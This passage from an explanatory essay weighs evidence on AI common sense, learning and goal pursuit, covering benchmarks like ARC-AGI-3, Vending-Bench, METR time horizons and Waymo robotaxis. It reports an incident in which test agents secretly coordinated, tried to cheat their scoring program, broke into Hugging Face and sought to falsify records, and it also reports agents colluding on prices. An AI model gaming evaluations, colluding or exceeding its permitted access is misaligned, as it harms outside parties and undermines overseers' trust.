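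A score of 90% on single sentences is a little less impressive than it looks. If a test includes both sentences of every pair, a program with that score has solved between 80% and 90% of the pairs, depending on how often it gets both sentences of a pair wrong. But that score is still far above guessing, and the test's creators had expected such a result to require common sense.

They no longer believe it does. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Marcus and another of the test's designers, cite a study by Yanai Elazar and others that attributed models' high scores to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from huge training sets. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the scores dropped significantly. The study covered only models that had been trained on this kind of problem, so it is weaker evidence about later models that passed without such training.

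Their other reason is that a model trained to resolve pronouns may be able to use its knowledge only for pronouns. A person who knows that a large thing won't fit into a small container can use this to load a van, follow a film about moving house or program a robot to pack boxes. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for solving one narrow problem, without making progress on the problem of understanding.

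The designers admit that they had expected more to follow from a pass, which makes their doubt look less like changing the rules after losing. They say they were wrong to assume that a machine must solve the problem the way people do. Their doubt is convincing for a model that only resolves pronouns, but less so for one that can also explain its answer, plan how to load the van and write the packing program. They suggest testing for wider abilities, for example by having a system read a long document and answer open questions, or carry out a new task from spoken instructions. Levesque had avoided such tests because they are harder to mark.

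### False beliefs and altered stories

Psychologists use a story about a toy moved from one box to another to test whether children understand false beliefs. A similar story involves a misleading label. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, reads the label. What does she think is in the bag?

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve new stories of this kind, which older models could not, and suggested that the ability was a by-product of learning language. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, then made small changes to the stories. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. Ullman argued that such mistakes should count for more than the successes, because a system that really tracked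 what Sam could see would not make them.

Kosinski's later version of the study addressed part of this objection. Each false-belief story came with matched versions in which the character knew the truth, and a model got credit only if it answered all of them correctly. GPT-4 still solved most of the sets, about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider range of social tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people did on false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognising when a speaker had been unknowingly tactless.

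Ullman had shown that GPT-3.5's success was shallow, but the matched stories make that explanation much less likely for GPT-4. The stories still do not test for the standard Brooks set for an eight-year-old's social understanding, which includes inferring from strangers' actions what they want and pointing out something they have missed. Nobody in the stories needs help, and the narrator mentions every fact that matters. Brooks also points out that it is very hard to invent the wordless experiments needed to study chimpanzees, dogs or very young children. Language models present the opposite difficulty, because they have read so many stories that a wordless test might be more informative.

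### Reworded arithmetic and trick questions

A team at Apple applied the same idea to school arithmetic in 2024. Their test, GSM-Symbolic, turns word problems into templates so that a program can change the names and numbers. Suppose Ana picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and the question is how many she has. Replacing Ana with Tom, or 12 with 14, does not change the method, so a system that has learned the method should do equally well on every version. The models' accuracy varied from version to version and tended to fall when the numbers changed.

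Accuracy fell much further when the team added an irrelevant remark that sounded relevant, such as that three of Tuesday's apples were rather small. Ana still has 27 apples, but a model that has learned to connect extra numbers with subtraction answers 24. The results don't fully support the team's conclusion that the models were matching patterns of reasoning from their training data and not really reasoning. Misleading remarks also lead people to subtract, so the drop counts against a model only to the extent that people's accuracy would fall less on the same questions. And a system that multiplies correctly most of the time has learned something about multiplication, even if a distracting clause can cause it to make mistakes.

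SimpleBench compares models with people on multiple-choice questions that look like puzzles but depend on ordinary knowledge. In a public example, someone drops ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the model must work out how many whole cubes remain. The numbers make it look like an arithmetic problem, but the ice has melted. When the test appeared in 2024, a small group of people without special training did far better than any model. Later models have narrowed the gap considerably. A remaining gap would show that a question's form can mislead models, but a high score would show little about how a model handles everyday situations, because a model trained on enough trick questions can learn to look for the trick.

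### Intuitive physics from video

The wording of a physics question can reveal its answer, so some researchers test models with video instead. Physics-IQ, from 2025, uses real recordings of simple experiments with falling objects, liquids, light and magnets. A video generator receives the beginning of a recording and produces the rest, and a program compares its version with the real one. Two recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, so the researchers used the difference between them to set the best score a model could reasonably get. All the generators they tested scored far below it. The realism of a generator's videos did not predict whether the events in them were physically correct.

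Meta's IntPhys 2, from the same year, borrows a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that should be impossible. It contains matched clips of possible and impossible events. In an impossible clip, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen drops. A model that predicts video should make larger prediction errors on this clip than on the ordinary version, while a model that answers questions can judge whether the clip is possible. People found the task easy, but most models did little better than chance on the harder scenes.

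These two results are better evidence for Brooks than the pronoun and arithmetic tests. Babies learn before they can talk that things still exist when out of sight, but models trained on huge amounts of video had apparently not learned it reliably. The evidence is from 2025, though, and video models have been improving fast, as Veo's progress with mazes showed. Also, a model that fails to predict a video may still have learned the rule. A language model can state that objects don't vanish behind screens and still have trouble following a particular ball.

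### ARC-AGI-3

In the tests so far, someone tells the system what to do. The ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, measures how well a system learns something unfamiliar. In its first version, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, which was supposed to make memorising useless.

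The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) concedes in *ARC-AGI-3* that the defence eventually failed. A company can have a model invent puzzles of this kind, check its solutions automatically and train it on millions of them until few rules are new to it. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in a grid to the colours used in ARC puzzles, though nobody had mentioned ARC or told it which number meant which colour.

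The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, players can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They get no instructions and are not told how to win, so they have to try things, work out how the objects behave, guess the aim and then plan how to reach it. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions do not help.

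The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on knowledge that they think everyone has, such as that objects persist and can collide. To check that two games were different, they tested whether one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate solutions. They also rejected levels that a player pressing keys at random would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to be unlike the 25 public ones.

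A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If it completes a level in *a* actions, and *h* is the number taken by roughly the middle-ranked of the people who completed it, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a limit on the credit for beating people. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. At 50 actions it scores 4%, and beyond that the foundation stops the attempt. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a system that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on each, it scores 10%.

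ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean any one person could solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to want a low human score, but the squared formula and the people who gave up make the estimate plausible.

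### One model with two scores

At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A system would earn the same score by completing only the easy first level, at human speed, in about one game out of thirteen. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% in a second set of runs.

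The two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that show the model each screen and carry out the action it chooses. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model keep notes from its visible reply, but not the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol kept having to work out the game again as a result. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

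ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, lets a company's model use these features. The table shows how much they affected Astra's results at several settings for reasoning length.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with its memory intact and reasoning set to "none" than with maximum reasoning and only its notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a comparison TNW had itself published without noting that the harnesses differed. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, and Astra's score with that harness was 62.7%, still eight times as high.

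The right score to use depends on its purpose. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks that a future general AI should succeed with it. But the Provider Adapter, which keeps a model's own reasoning, gives a fairer comparison with the people who took the test, because they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Keeping this reasoning gives the model no hints about any particular game, unlike the kind of help that ARC Prize had warned about in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. In that paper, a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the games raised Claude's score from 0 to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0 on another.

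With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected even successful machines to need much more trial and error than people, and says it was wrong, at least for frontier models. Once these models grasp how a game works, they play it in about as few actions as a person. Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand it invented as it played. One note recorded the turn and the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Such notes are better evidence of learning than the score alone, because they show which rules Astra had found and how it planned to use them.

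Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while a person who completed a game cost the foundation about $18.

### What follows from a perfect score

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation and a step change in what frontier models can do, but does not claim that Astra is a general AI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this. Unlike a hospital ward, the games are small, their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each has a definite end.

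By late November 2026, ARC Prize had published scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and above 97% for models from Google and Anthropic. These scores cannot safely be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because the choice of harness alone can change a score by more than 30 points. Comparing results across the three versions of the test is more informative.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
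| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

DeepSeek's model is four points behind GPT-6.2 on the first version but 94 points behind on the third. A high score on the first version was meant to show general skill at learning, but for several models it evidently doesn't. The leading models may do well on a fourth version, since they have passed all three, but they may likewise do much worse, and nobody can tell which from these scores.

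Some users already complain that GPT-6.2 is less impressive at work than at games. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays reports that the model interrupts long tasks with odd questions and repeats steps in a loop. On one index of programming ability, it scored no higher than the previous Astra. The complaints are second-hand and prove little, but a system can learn a new game quickly and still be frustrating to work with.

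### Tests made for people

The Winograd schemas are a nearly perfect example of Brooks's objection that an exam made for people does not measure the same thing in a machine. Their designers knew this kind of argument well and took great care to prevent shortcuts, but still found that a program could pass without the knowledge people use.

His objection has less force against ARC-AGI-3. Kocijan and colleagues note that a substitute problem does little harm if it is close to the real target. Choosing what a pronoun refers to is very different from having common sense, but learning an unknown game in few moves is itself a case of learning something new, however the learner does it. A high score therefore shows the ability directly in at least one kind of situation. ARC Prize can still be mistaken about how new the games were to the model, because a company could train on thousands of invented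 games, as the foundation suspects happened with the grids.

Brooks prefers long acquaintance with a system to tests. That would catch a model that asks strange questions halfway through a job, but it can also lead people to overrate a machine. His objection is more useful as a reason to demand evidence about how a system succeeds and whether it still succeeds after a change that should not matter. GPT-3.5 failed this standard when a bag in a test question was made transparent. Astra met it in more than fifty games it had not seen, though that evidence is limited to games.

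## Whether AI agents pursue goals

Astra had to work out for itself how to win each game in ARC-AGI-3, and it kept trying until it won. This looks like part of what Brooks called volition, but other people had chosen the games and started the program. Volition includes several abilities that a system may have separately:

- Holding a goal over time, so that later actions serve the same end as earlier ones.
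- Choosing means, or picking actions for what they will bring about.
- Adapting to obstacles by trying something else when an action fails.
- Maintaining itself, as a Roomba does to a small extent when it finds its charger.
- Having aims that nobody set.

A machine may be dangerous without having all of these, as Russell and MIRI argued, but each is easier to look for than volition as a whole. An ordinary image classifier has none of them. It processes each picture independently and returns probabilities, so its answers never affect its later inputs.

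### How an agent loop works

The loop that turns a language model into an agent can be very simple, as Backlund and Petersson (2025) show in *Vending-Bench*. A program keeps a record of the instructions, the model's actions and their results. On each turn the model receives this record, or the latest part of it, and writes its next action. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.

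*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had to arrange five simulated blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height.

1. The program sent the task and the list of permitted actions. The model wrote that it first needed the heights, and asked to measure block *a*.
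2. The program replied "9.65 cm" and added this to the record.
3. The model measured the other blocks once each and got 5.26 cm for *b*, 10.17 for *c*, 10.29 for *d* and 11.32 for *e*.
4. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but decided to go ahead anyway.
5. It stacked the blocks and ended up with a poor arrangement.

By these readings, the best arrangement puts *d* and *e* in one tower (21.61 cm) and the rest in the other (25.08 cm). Swapping *c* and *d* would change each tower by only 0.12 cm, while a single reading of such a block is typically wrong by about 1 cm. Averaging 25 readings would have reduced the typical error to about 0.2 cm.

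The model kept its goal because the record repeated the instructions on every turn. It also chose a means to that goal when it measured a block, which is useful only for a later step. To test whether models could adapt, Everitt and colleagues had the program replace a fifth of the actions with random ones in some tasks. A block might then land on the wrong tower, but the next message showed where it was, and the model could move it.

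A model that has learned only to continue text can do some of this, because people often write about making plans and correcting mistakes. Reinforcement learning strengthens the ability when engineers score whole runs instead of single answers. In a simple version, each run changes the weights θ by an amount proportional to

$$(R - \bar{R}) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here *R* is the score for the run, R̄ is the average score, and π is the probability that the model gave to action *a* at step *t*, given the record *h* up to then. If a run scores above average, every action in it becomes more likely. Suppose engineers score the block task by the height of the shorter tower. Runs with repeated measurements will tend to score higher, so the model will learn to measure more without being told to. The same process will reinforce cheating if cheating raises the score.

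### Whether models use the skills they have

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt and colleagues separated the two by testing each skill on its own, then estimating how well the model would do on the whole task if it used all its skills fully. Their measure of goal-directedness is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

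In an invented example, a model has to build the highest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 9 cm tall. Choosing at random would give an average height of 15.33 cm. If the model measures well enough to average 16.9 cm but its towers average only 16.3 cm, it scores (16.3 − 15.33)/(16.9 − 15.33), or about 0.62. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

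Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most did not use their skills fully. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. Telling Gemini to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

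The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test where a tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that persistence is a fairly stable property of a model.

However, the score covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may also have trained their models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those goals at the expense of the stated one. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

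### Agents that run a business

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal for much longer. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee to run a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. The model's input includes only the most recent part of the record, so the agent must keep notes on everything else.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. In its best run, Claude tracked each product's average daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476.

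In Claude's shortest run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its attempt to restock failed. It then wrongly concluded that the business had failed, announced that it was closing, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee continued. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, so running out of memory is probably not the main explanation.

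Later models have faced harder conditions. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and runs for a simulated year. In a competitive version, three agents ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182.

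These results are good evidence that agents can now pursue a stated goal through many changes of circumstance. They are weaker evidence of how agents do this because, as *AutoVend* (2026) notes, final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. Real customers can also divert an agent from its goal. When Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025, it lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes well below cost.

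### METR's time horizons

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

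where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 120 minutes and an invented β of 0.7, the model succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. A horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty. It doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

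*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, which suggests that agents became better at keeping to their goals and getting around obstacles.

The longest horizons are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model starts failing half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it had few that were long enough. Of its 228 tasks, 31 were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). If a model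 solves most of those, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200 hours.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low standard and that the tasks are all software development. Agents also succeed less often in ordinary work, where instructions are less clear and nobody can check results automatically. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from OpenAI's internal figures that its agents complete 80% of real research tasks only when those tasks take a person about 16 minutes. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the proportion of such tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

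In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

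A model can have a short time horizon even if it keeps track of its goal. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR attributes much of the gap on computer tasks to poor perception. A long horizon is better evidence that a model keeps track of its goal, because the model could hardly finish a day's programming without doing so in some way.

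### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the experiments so far, agents mostly pursued the goals that people gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill went far beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

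OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and accidentally made some impossible. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, many about how to cheat the program that scored the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR inferred that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, not steal the answers. The agents hoped that records held by Hugging Face would contain clues. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined it because they thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their "peers". Many also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they wrote about deceiving the scoring program but never people.

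The incident is strong evidence that agents can choose means and adapt to obstacles. No instruction mentioned Hugging Face, but the agents attacked the company to get a passing score in a test. One agent divided the work among hundreds of others, and the group tried several approaches at once. The agents sought information and access because these were useful for something else, which is close to what Bostrom predicted.

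The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about their actions. METR relied heavily on what the agents wrote before they acted, which may omit or misdescribe what caused their actions. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

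### Goals, training or imitation

One reading of the incident is that the agents really had a goal, such as getting a passing score. Another is that training and instructions gave them that goal. A third is that the agents had no goal and were producing the kind of text people write when pursuing one.

A goal can come from training and still be real, just as people really want food even though evolution gave them hunger. Whether something in a system works as a goal is therefore a separate question from where it came from.

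Some evidence suggests that AI agents imitate goal pursuit rather than pursue goals. Claude's messages about the collapse of its vending business read like a workplace drama, and its claim to be wearing a blazer served no commercial purpose. Researchers can test this by changing which actions serve the goal while leaving the familiar cues in place. An agent that pursues the goal should change its behavior, while an imitator should keep following the cues.

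In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, pursues goals in mazes written as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. The agent mostly did what the goal required, but keys also influenced it when they didn't help it reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

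The researchers also trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the agent's internal numbers. The reconstructed map showed approximately where the agent and the goal were. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on this map. Some of them must have been correct by chance, because in an open maze two of the four possible moves are often correct. But the result suggests that the agent sometimes went wrong because its map was inaccurate, not because it had stopped pursuing the goal.

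Finding a map in the network does not prove that the agent uses it. A stronger test is to change the network's record of the goal's location and see whether the agent heads for the new location. Arghal and colleagues tried a version of this, but the agent's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, so they could not establish that the map causes the agent's moves.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any test of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry, and a single run is consistent with all three. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen description fits the behaviour. They are right that no experiment can rule out every alternative description. But some descriptions predict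 the mouse's behaviour better than others, and researchers can test them by replacing the cheese with bread and seeing what the mouse does.

Finding out where a goal came from requires experiments on training. According to The Decoder, one question METR proposes for future investigations is whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. If engineers trained the same model without those runs and the cheating disappeared, that would be strong evidence that the runs had caused it. Engineers could also change the instructions to tell agents that their runs would not be scored. If the agents then stopped attacking the scoring program, they were probably after the score. If they continued, they must have had some other reason.

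### Self-maintenance and aims nobody set

None of these experiments shows an agent maintaining itself over a long period. An agent in Vending-Bench has to keep its business solvent, but the model behind it does not depend on the business. Like AlphaGo, these agents relied on people for their processors, electricity and repairs.

The Hugging Face incident gives some evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test, and some ended their own runs in the process. They may not have been giving up much, since other agents recruited those with little of their allowance left and in one case argued that the recruit had no score left to lose.

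The agents' inclination to help peers is the best candidate for an aim that nobody set, since OpenAI had meant them to have no peers. But training may explain it, because companies train their models to be helpful and the training text is full of people helping their colleagues. Helping also served the agents' attempts to get a passing score. OpenAI did not intend the agents to cheat, but it had set the test and had a program score it, so even the cheating served a goal that people had supplied.

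Better evidence would come from an agent with no task and some spare computing power. If it took up the same project in many different settings, and continued even when doing so reduced its reward in training, the project would be hard to explain by its instructions or reward. Researchers would then have to check whether earlier training explained it. They should not dismiss every aim that comes from training as set by someone else, because by that standard no trained machine could have an aim of its own, and neither could people, whose aims come from evolution and upbringing.

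Brooks was therefore wrong if he meant that deep learning cannot produce a system that pursues a goal for days, choosing its own methods. He could reply that the agents also needed a loop, a record and a task supplied from outside the model, and that without these a language model does nothing until someone sends it text.

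## Cars, robots, forecasts and surveys

A driverless taxi also works in a loop and gets its task from a person, but it has to perceive a street full of people who do unexpected things. Brooks, who has followed this technology closely, published dated predictions about cars, robots and AI in January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. His critics can check these predictions, unlike most of his broader arguments about superintelligence.

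### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. By December it had 15 markets. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, though Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

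Waymo compares its crash count with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five cities with nobody at the wheel. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars had about 182. The difference is the 841 crashes, or 82%, that Waymo says its cars avoided. Waymo's count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

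Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. That is 55 fewer crashes, or about three instead of about 58. With so few cases, three more would lower the reduction to about 90%, so this figure is less certain than the one for all injuries, but the difference is still very large.

These are Waymo's own calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which has no stake in the company, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, they had more. The institute counted a different kind of crash over an earlier period, so its 68% can't be used to check Waymo's 82%, but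 it supports the claim that the cars are safer overall.

Both comparisons cover only the places where Waymo chooses to drive. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks adds that Waymo took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents. The data therefore show that a machine can drive more safely than people in chosen parts of certain cities, but not that it could do so in a snowbound village.

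Even so, this result favors Brooks's critics. Waymo's cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, so they do not perceive a street as a person does, yet they hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Brooks would answer that avoiding collisions is only part of driving.

### The people who help the cars

Brooks describes three groups of people who support each Waymo. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote workers advise the car when it is unsure what to do. Gig workers, who find jobs through an app called Honk, deal with small physical problems. Brooks says they are paid about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

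The remote workers normally advise the car rather than steer it. The car sends a question, a worker answers, and the car's software can accept or reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars driving over four million miles a week. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) says they work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car.

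Companies keep secret how often their cars need help. Brooks writes that people believe it happens every few miles, but he gives no source. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for the figure, and all of them refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo's staffing roughly limits how much help people can give its cars. Seventy people working around the clock supply about 42 million seconds of attention a week, or 10.6 seconds for each of the four million miles. If the cars sent a request every three miles, a worker would have about 32 seconds for each one, with no pauses in between. Brooks's figure is therefore possible only if most answers are quick. The same arithmetic shows that people can't be secretly driving the cars, since driving a mile through a city takes several minutes.

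The advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus displaying its stop sign, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Every company had assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that this assurance was too strong, though not how often such failures happen.

In November 2025, a delivery truck was parked outside Brooks's house on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. A Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed up, and had to do this twice more before it turned round, probably on a remote worker's instructions. He thought any human driver would have seen that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have found another route.

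His story is consistent with the safety data. Crash statistics don't include incidents where a car blocks a street or needs a stranger to shoo it away, so a car can be very safe and still be poor at working out what the people around it are doing.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a junction with dark lights as if it had a stop sign on every side, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do this. But some of the cars stopped at or in the middle of junctions and stayed there.

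Brooks wrote that the cars seemed to be waiting for green lights that never came. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but at some of them they sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

Once the staff are fully occupied, a small increase in requests can make cars wait much longer. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If the cars send 15 a minute, they wait only briefly. If a power cut raises this to 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest one will wait 15 minutes. Requests are usually spread out because the cars need help for unrelated reasons, but a power cut affects all of them at once.

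Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator more detail. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to fetch it. Some stops had ordinary causes such as traffic, and Waymo did not say how many happened at dark lights.

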